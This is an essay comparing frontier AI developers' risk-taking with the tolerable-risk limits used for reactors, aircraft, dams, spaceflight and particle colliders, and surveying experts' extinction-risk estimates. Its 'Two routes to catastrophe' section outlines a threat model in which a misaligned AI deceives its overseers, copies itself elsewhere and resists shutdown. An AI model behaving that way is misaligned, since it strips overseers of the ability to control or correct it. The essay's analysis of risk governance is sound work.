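# Are AI Companies Taking Too Much Risk? A Comparison with Other High-Stakes Fields, and What Responsible Conduct Would Require

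## What is being judged and the terms needed to judge it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Leaders of several such companies have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and their companies continue to build it. Whether that is responsible is partly a moral question and partly an engineering one. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies routinely face similar questions about how much danger a company may create for other people and who decides. Engineers and regulators in those fields have terms for discussing these questions, and most of the terms also apply to AI.

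In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and three of his co-founders signed a public statement on extinction risk, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Such warnings became much more forceful in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI's chief scientist,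 Jakub Pachocki, said that racing towards AI that builds its own successors was risky, and that he favored both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow down, Fortune (2026) reported.

Critics call this hype, meant to raise valuations and to invite regulation that would suit the incumbents. Some of the evidence that the warnings are sincere is weak. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Companies have every reason to list all conceivable dangers in such a document, although few if any had ever listed that one, as Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) pointed out. The 2023 signatures are better evidence, since they came years before the company filed to sell shares. A remark by Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, is also better evidence. He said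 that the more senior employees tend to be more worried, which is hard to explain if the warnings were made up for outsiders.

Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The company's conduct has since changed, though modestly. On November 30 Amodei announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment first (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

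### The companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, which a panel of outside experts graded in July. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists under its newer name, SpaceXAI). Three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one, Mistral, is French. Such lists date quickly, and this one should also include the Chinese companies Moonshot and MiniMax. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second overall in one independent ranking in July, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026). Amazon, until recently better known for renting out computers to run other companies' models, released a strong model of its own in December, according to *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* (PYMNTS).

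Kimi K3 and Ergo are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. The first estimate compares kinds of release and the second compares countries, but by either one, the followers catch up to the leaders' current models within about a year.

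The puzzle of why companies build a product they fear applies best to Anthropic and OpenAI, and not to all of these developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who ranked Mistral last, the company's leaders consistently downplay the danger and at times dismiss it. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports Mistral's reply that the institute's framework does not suit how it develops models. A critic cannot fairly accuse Mistral of acting against its stated beliefs, but can still ask whether those beliefs are right and whether the company has taken enough care to find out.

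### Two routes to catastrophe

In one kind of scenario, people lose control of an AI system. Developers train a model rather than writing its goals line by line, and the training may produce a misaligned system, one that pursues something other than what they intended. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a sufficiently capable misaligned system could deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which do the same, until humans can no longer follow or check the process. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without much more robust alignment, and thinks most people could die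 as a result. Hubinger has a similar fear. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he said that the risk from current models was low and that he was concerned about their self-improved successors.

Misuse can happen even when a model is not misaligned. A person who wants to kill uses the model as an expert assistant, and the model causes harm by doing what its user asks. The usual examples are designing a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack that cripples power or water supplies. Anthropic names both uses in its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and says it blocks them by using guardrails and vetting the users who get access to sensitive abilities.

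Misuse and loss of control call for different defenses. A developer can guard against misuse by making the model refuse harmful requests, monitoring how customers use it, and protecting it from theft. Much of this fails for an open-weight model, because someone who has downloaded it can retrain it to stop refusing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He also counts economic disruption among the serious risks of AI. It may well be one, but it is different from mass death and calls for a different comparison.

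### What a risk is

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out two widely used definitions of risk, both from the international standards bodies. Their general standard for managers defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while their guide for safety standards defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The 93 pages of "risk factors" in Anthropic's filing cover risks in the managers' sense. In passages excerpted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company tells investors that a serious AI incident could hurt its business by bringing reputational damage and sweeping regulation. The safety definition is the right one for judging the company's conduct towards everyone else.

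A probability also needs a period, normally a year. Two refinery examples come from *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. The hazards are real, though the figures are made up. A valve might have a one in ten chance each year of scalding a worker with steam when opened, while a toxic gas leak might have a one in 10,000 chance of poisoning an operator. The leak is a thousand times less likely but considerably worse, so an assessor would need to know both likelihood and severity to rank the two hazards. Over ten years, the chance of at least one scalding from the same valve rises to about two in three.

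The severity needs to be stated just as exactly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when researchers give their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization. Two people who both say 10% may therefore disagree a great deal. The term "catastrophic risk" covers the whole range. It means the chance of an event that kills very many people or does comparable lasting damage, up to human extinction.

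Inherent risk is the risk an activity would carry without any safeguards. Residual risk is what remains after all the safeguards are counted, and it is the risk that matters to the people exposed. The difference between the two is how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or at least how much the company believes they do. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen has a high inherent risk. Its residual risk may be small if its refusals hold up, but if a clever prompt can get around them, the residual risk is nearly as high as the inherent risk, however much the company has spent on safeguards.

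Safety engineers compare the residual risk with a criterion. If the risk is too high, they add precautions and assess it again until it meets the criterion. A tolerable risk is one that a regulator or society accepts on stated conditions, in return for a benefit. Ziosi and colleagues put setting the criteria in the planning stage, before the analysis. This order is important because a company that chooses its limit after seeing its result will rarely find that it has failed.

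### Compared with what, and borne by whom

The discussion so far has treated the risk as coming from a single source, such as a valve. AI has many developers, so the absolute risk, which is the total from all of them, can differ greatly from the marginal risk, which is what one model or company adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the whole industry has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the chance would be 9.5% if one company closed. That company's marginal risk is half a percentage point. It could be negative if the company's example made its rivals more careful.

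Amodei (2026) uses this kind of reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building the technology would forgo its benefits or simply leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Whether that is true is an empirical question, but the form of the argument is awkward because every company in the industry can truthfully make it at once while the total risk remains 10%.

Who bears a risk matters as well as how large it is. Crewed spaceflight is very dangerous, but people accept it because the astronauts know the danger and choose it. AI developers, in the words of the MIRI essay, accept risk "on humanity's behalf". Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is good, but it understates the problem in one respect, because people cannot opt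 out of the risk from AI the way a passenger can get off a plane.

Some risks are neither fully voluntary nor fully imposed. A refinery worker takes on some danger for a wage, and a driver endangers pedestrians but is also a pedestrian at other times. Anthropic's investors are near the voluntary end because they receive 93 pages of warnings and can decline to invest. A person who has never used the company's products gets no such choice, and neither that person nor their heirs could count on compensation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company telling investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

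### Three different charges

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, accusing them of "gambling with our lives". This could mean that the risk is too high, that the companies take too little care, or that no company is entitled to impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Coxon probably meant all three, but they are separate claims with separate evidence, and answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

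Take a company that stores toxic gas in a tank beside a town. The town council, fully informed and after a fair vote, has licensed the tank, and the operator does everything that the best engineers know how to do. But nobody yet knows how to store this gas well, and every year there is a one-in-fifty chance of a leak that kills hundreds. The risk is too high, although the operator is careful and has permission. The council made a bad bargain. (One might reply that a risk people knowingly accept cannot be too high, but then no licensing authority could ever make a mistake.)

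If the tank were so small that a complete leak would at worst sting the eyes of someone at the fence, the danger would be slight. But the company would still be careless, even with its license, if its managers had skipped their inspections and a relief valve had rusted shut without anyone noticing. One would not want the same managers in charge of anything bigger.

In the final case, the company has good engineers again and the chance of a fatal leak falls to one in a hundred million a year, but the company has no license. It built the tank over a weekend and told nobody. It is hard to call the danger excessive or the engineering careless, but the residents still have a legitimate complaint because the decision was not the company's to make.

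In practice the charges are related. Carelessness usually raises the level of risk and always makes it harder to know. A very small risk also needs less permission; we let strangers drive past our houses without asking us first. But separating the charges helps clarify the argument about AI. Someone can think extinction is far-fetched and still find a developer's testing careless, or admire the testing and still think that the remaining danger is far too great or that elected governments should be the ones to accept or refuse it. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the manufacturers.

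Amodei's main defense is that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI, so he rejects the picture of a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He is surely right, but this leaves open how large the risk is once developers have done their best, and who authorized them to run it. His proposal that regulators should have the power to block training and release addresses the question of authority, but only for the future. Congress has not passed such a law, and developers are still building in the meantime.

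This assessment first describes the limits that other dangerous fields set on risk, estimates the risk that AI developers take, and compares the two. It then covers whether one can fault the companies without predicting a catastrophe, how strong their reasons for going ahead are, how they approve models, and what they do after failures. It ends with what a responsible developer would do and what governments would have to require.

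## How other fields decide how much deadly risk to accept

No one can run a railway, a refinery or a reactor at zero risk, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, a government agency usually decides, and companies then have to show that they comply. Some of these systems are fairly recent. Congress passed its first safety law for federally owned dams only in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho burst.

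### The British limits

Britain has explained its reasoning more fully than most countries. Sir Frank Layfield, who led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station in the 1980s, recommended that the authorities explain publicly what level of risk they considered tolerable. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published a comparison of nuclear risks with other risks. Some people thought public discussion was unwise because it would create new worries, but HSE argued that many people were already worried and ought to have an accurate account.

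HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which covers hazardous work in general, describes three ways a regulator can limit risk. The regulator can hold that everyone has a right to a minimum level of protection, and forbid anything riskier whatever its benefits. It can weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm the precaution would prevent. Or it can require the best available technology and accept whatever risk remains. HSE found each approach inadequate on its own. Regulators who start from rights tend to plan for far-fetched worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits puts no upper limit on the risk. Requiring the best available technology would mean that a furniture maker needed a workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

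HSE therefore combines them. Its ceiling for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. For members of the public, on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society", the ceiling is 1 in 10,000. HSE treats a risk above the ceiling as unacceptable however useful the activity is, apart from exceptional cases such as rescue work. For both groups, it regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable and seldom asks for further precautions. By comparison, a person's chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year.

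Risks in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company has to keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for these calculations. Suppose an alarm would prevent one death every thousand years on average and would last for 20 years. It would prevent 0.02 deaths over that time, a benefit worth £20,000. If the alarm cost £25,000, the company would have to buy it, because the cost would not be grossly more than the benefit. If it cost £2 million, the company could refuse.

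No statute has defined "grossly disproportionate", and the British government now thinks that nuclear regulators have been too strict. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) concluded that ministers, not individual regulators, must define the national standard for tolerable risk. Ministers then promised to write a definition of "grossly disproportionate" into law, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. The government also promised to keep its standards in line with international norms. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is reconsidering a similar duty. In July it proposed to stop requiring companies to keep radiation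 "as low as reasonably achievable", according to Zhang (2026) in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) expects the final rule in February 2027. The change would apply to radiation doses and leave the goals for reactor accidents as they are.

Most British industries are far safer than the ceilings require. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related trades died at work, against a ceiling of 1 in 1,000. The figure for service industries was about 1 in 390,000. A member of the public had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of dying from a gas explosion, fire or carbon monoxide leak. HSE accepts that its ceilings "rarely bite", partly because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control.

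Public feeling often matters more than the measured risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government required licenses for companies that run adventure activities, a measure normally reserved for things like explosives and nuclear plants. The regulators acknowledged when they proposed the licenses that the historic death rate was low, but people expected a very high standard of care from anyone who takes other people's children out to sea.

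### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk can still allow a substantial risk of many people dying at once. For example, suppose a chemical plant has 5,000 neighbors and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a gas leak that would kill 50 of them. Each neighbor's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, only a tenth of the British ceiling. But few governments would be comfortable with a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of a town losing 50 people at once.

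Engineers deal with this by drawing a frequency-fatality curve, or FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line that slopes downwards, so that larger death tolls have to be rarer, and a plant whose curve rises above the line is too dangerous. HSE published one point on such a line. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary plant's frequency would be five times this limit.

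The rest of the line depends on its slope. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, one killing 500 people may happen no more than once in 50,000 years, and one killing 5,000 no more than once in 500,000. The product of deaths and frequency stays at 0.01 a year along the whole line. A regulator who thinks one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each will draw a steeper line. For chemical plants, Dutch planners have used a line on which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare. In 1980 advisers to the NRC proposed a milder version, which raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 100 deaths would count as about 250. The commission's eventual goals do not include this kind of weighting.

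HSE's point comes from a study of the oil and chemical installations around Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the results, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the companies had made improvements. The figure therefore reflects what one government tolerated in one place. HSE warns that the figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It also accepts that society may reject some hazards outright because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

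The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the American West, lowers the yearly chance of a dam failure it will tolerate in proportion to the number of people the failure would kill, according to Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*. Its guideline is about 0.001 expected deaths a year per dam, so a failure that would kill 100 people should have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. This is ten times as strict as the British line. The bureau uses the guideline mainly to decide which dams to repair and how soon, and applies ALARP to dams on either side of it. The Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, aims by 2050 to limit the yearly chance of drowning in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind its main flood defenses. The defenses have to be stronger still where a breach could kill many people.

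### Reactors, aircraft and spacecraft

For about 20 years, American regulators licensed nuclear reactors without stating how safe was safe enough, and they had no way to calculate it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2025, dates the first usable method to a 1975 study. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. The agency issued trial goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986, and has not changed them since.

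The NRC based its safety goals on the dangers that Americans already faced. Its principle was that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life of anyone living nearby. For people within a mile of the plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the chance of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying of cancer from any other cause. The NRC thought these limits were low enough that neighbors need have no special concern, but it did not say that any higher risk would be significant. Designers of new reactors now use figures of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year for these goals, which imply annual background risks of about 1 in 2,000 for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer.

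An engineer can't easily tell whether a pump or valve meets a goal like that, since the number of deaths also depends on the wind and on how fast people evacuate. The NRC therefore added benchmarks for events inside the plant. Damage to the reactor core, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so a country with 100 reactors at the benchmark should expect one such accident a century.) A large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff spent several years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make this benchmark far stricter than the health goals it was meant to support. They now mostly use a benchmark of one in 100,000 reactor-years for a large early release, meaning one that happens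 before people nearby can evacuate.

The commission decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Operators therefore do not have to demonstrate that they meet the core damage figure, although Behrens and Özcan say they do. NRC staff use the figures chiefly to judge whether the regulations as a whole are good enough. By Zamalloa-Chion's count, Canada, Finland, France and Russia all use a nominally stricter core damage figure of 1 in 100,000, while Japan uses the American figure.

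The American goals do not cover sabotage or the theft of nuclear material, because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks. They also do not cover the loss of land. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan drove well over 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed very few people, if any, so the accident would have little effect on a measure that counts only deaths. After Fukushima, the NRC considered treating economic harm as equal to harm to health, but decided against it.

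The most famous limit comes from aviation, where a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board should have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight hour. For a failure that would seriously injure or kill a few passengers, the limit is 1 in 10 million, so here too worse outcomes have to be rarer. Regulators derived the 1 in a billion limit from past accidents. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of 1 in 10 million for all system failures together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided that limit equally among them. The 1 in a billion limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, such as the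 loss of all flight controls, and the chance of a crash from any cause is much higher.

Spaceflight is at the other extreme. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the chance of losing the crew below 1 in 270 for a mission of about seven months. American launch rules are much stricter about risks to people on the ground, who have not volunteered. The most exposed member of the public may face no more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty from any one launch.

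### Risks to everyone

In rare cases, scientists have had to consider whether their own work might kill everyone. No regulator had set a limit on that risk, so they either made up their own or used none.

During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, reportedly said he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million. The calculations gave a slightly lower figure, and the project went on.

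The story may not be true. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who in 1959 published her recollection of a conversation with Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts believes Buck because Compton lived for another three years and never contradicted her. That is thin evidence, and it is a little suspicious that the answer fell just under the limit. Still, three in a million is the only figure on record from the project. Given the world's population at the time, it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, which Compton may have been willing to accept in a war against the Nazis. Even so, according to Buck, he said it would be better to live as their slaves than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

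In 1999, news reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York, might destroy the Earth. The main worry was about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. A committee of physicists answered that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Depending on the assumptions, this gave an upper bound on the risk of between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000. A separate team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, calculated a bound of 2 in 100 million for ten years of running and called it "a safe and stringent upper bound". The Brookhaven committee at first called its bounds comfortable. In the final version of its paper, it removed that word and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

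The physicist Adrian Kent thought both groups far too relaxed. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent pointed out that no one would let the experiment go ahead if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. Starting from the limits that governments set on radiation, he proposed a ceiling for extinction of 1 in a quadrillion (a million billion) a year, and a far lower one if future generations count. Extending HSE's line to the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive, a use HSE never intended, gives about 1 in 800 billion a year. These figures differ too much for any of them to be called the accepted limit, but all of them, including Compton's, are very small.

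Kent also wanted people with no stake in an experiment to agree on the limit well beforehand. Something like this has happened for rocks from Mars, which might conceivably carry life. In 2012 a panel of the European Science Foundation recommended that any mission bringing samples back should have less than a one in a million chance of releasing a single unsterilized particle a hundredth of a micrometer across or larger. This limit is stricter than a direct comparison with Compton's figure suggests, because it applies to the escape rather than the disaster. For anyone to die, the particle would also have to contain something alive that could survive and do harm on Earth.

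Biologists have managed risk without setting a numerical limit. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, since nobody could estimate the danger. Scientists complied, and a conference the next year let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which regulators relaxed as the experiments turned out to be safe. Berg said much later that the committee had overestimated the risk, but that with no data it had been sensible to be careful.

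### When the calculation may be wrong

In 2008, when CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, critics feared that it would create a black hole. The physicists never published a probability. But Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of the danger, said at a conference that the probability was less than 1 in 10^40 (a one followed by 40 zeros), according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That may be more certainty than anyone can justify.

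Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody can. A safety study gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the study's own argument is sound. To get the actual probability, one must also allow for a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplied together, these put the risk from a possible flaw at one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times what the report states, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would make almost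 no difference to the total.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals give. The CERN team's argument about strangelets had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to 0.3%. Famous experts with a great deal at stake make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, so the explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

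The Brookhaven argument also had a flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even in a universe where planets often blow up, anyone alive to check would find that their own had survived so far. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw was harmless, but no one knew that when the collider was switched on.

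A mistake in most estimates could just as well make the risk look too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the true risk to be lower and a great deal for it to be higher. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, because no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to do so.

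The weakest point is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. A mistake in a proof that something is harmless does not make it dangerous, and the colliders may well have been safe regardless of the quality of the papers. Ord and colleagues concede that they have very little idea what this probability is, but they show how small it would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would need to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume a chance that low without an argument.

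A second, independent argument helps a lot, because both would have to fail. The black-hole study had three. Several theories predict that small black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left dangerous ones in the Earth. And if they are both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would have eaten dense stars that astronomers can still see. This is much more convincing than a string of zeros. (The correction matters only for very small estimates. For a risk that the experts already put at 10%, it might change the answer to 10.001%.)

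### How well the limits hold in practice

NASA lost two Space Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with seven astronauts on each. That is about 1 in 68 flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the Challenger inquiry, found that before the disaster NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100,000. The engineers he spoke to thought it was closer to 1 in 100, which was about right.

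Nuclear power has done better, though not as well as its benchmarks. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them have had major core melts, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, or roughly 1 in 7,000 if Fukushima counts as one accident. The American benchmark is 1 in 10,000. With so few accidents, we can't conclude much about reactors running today, especially since Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed. But there is no sign that reactors are safer than calculated.

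A plant's estimated risk can change a great deal without any change to the plant. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two nuclear plants in Tennessee, have the same design and owner. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry, Watts Bar was first calculated to be about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, and after some recalculation only twice as likely. The group adds that a backup shutdown system in some other reactors has proved much less reliable than the risk assessments assumed. The assessments are still useful because they require engineers to list the ways a plant could fail and find out which matter most, and engineers often discover something worth fixing. But the claim that a plant "meets 1 in 10,000" rests on a certain kind of analysis, not on 10,000 years of observation.

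This is even more true of aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to build up a billion flight hours, so nobody can check the limit by waiting. Manufacturers show that they meet it by combining the measured failure rates of individual parts with assumptions about how the parts and the pilots will behave. This usually works very well, and flying is extremely safe. But it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty sensor had set off a system that pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that the pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds.

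## How much risk AI developers appear to be taking

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has records comparable to the decades of data on sensors, pilots and crashes that Boeing's engineers could consult. Almost every published estimate of the risk is therefore someone's opinion, and the estimates range from well below 1% to 99.99%. Much of the spread arises because people are estimating different outcomes over different periods.

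### People inside the companies

Of the three Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September 2026, only Hubinger gave a probability. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, an unusually clear estimate because it specifies both an outcome and a period. It covers the whole field, not just Anthropic. Coxon gave only a deadline, the end of the decade. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, thought extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years. His worry is that developers can nudge models towards better behavior but cannot robustly align them, and that insofar as they have a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to train their own successors.

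Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to more fear in private. If so, the publicly stated figures are too low, though outsiders can't check this. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right.

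Company heads have been vaguer than Hubinger. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He was answering a question about his p(doom), a term he said he hates, and the reported figure does not specify a time period. Musk has said about 20%. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

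Prominent researchers outside these companies disagree even more. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton has also said that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

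### Surveys of researchers

A few famous people may not be typical of their field. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The group asked some of them how likely future AI advances were, with no time limit, to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2% according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave much higher figures.

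AI Impacts asked other researchers, picked at random, slightly different questions. When the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, the median was 10% instead of 5%. This is illogical, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Presumably a concrete story is easier to believe. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the original question left the median at 5%. The researchers did not calculate these answers, but the answers do suggest that the typical researcher has in mind a risk of a few percent, not one in a million.

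AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to doubt that the result arose because worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Respondents who said they had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. So campaigners did not produce the figure, but it is partly based on the answers of people who have barely considered the subject.

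Selection can greatly affect the results in other groups. People who came to a public event at Harvard University about extinction risk from AI answered nearly the same question, and their average before the event began was 50.5%. A change in the wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that people who weren't worried didn't attend.

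In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided probabilities because they think these conceal how uncertain and varied scientists' views are. They invited 99,516 researchers in mid-2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited (their reported rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey). Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, and 87% of respondents thought the benefits of AI would at least balance the risks.

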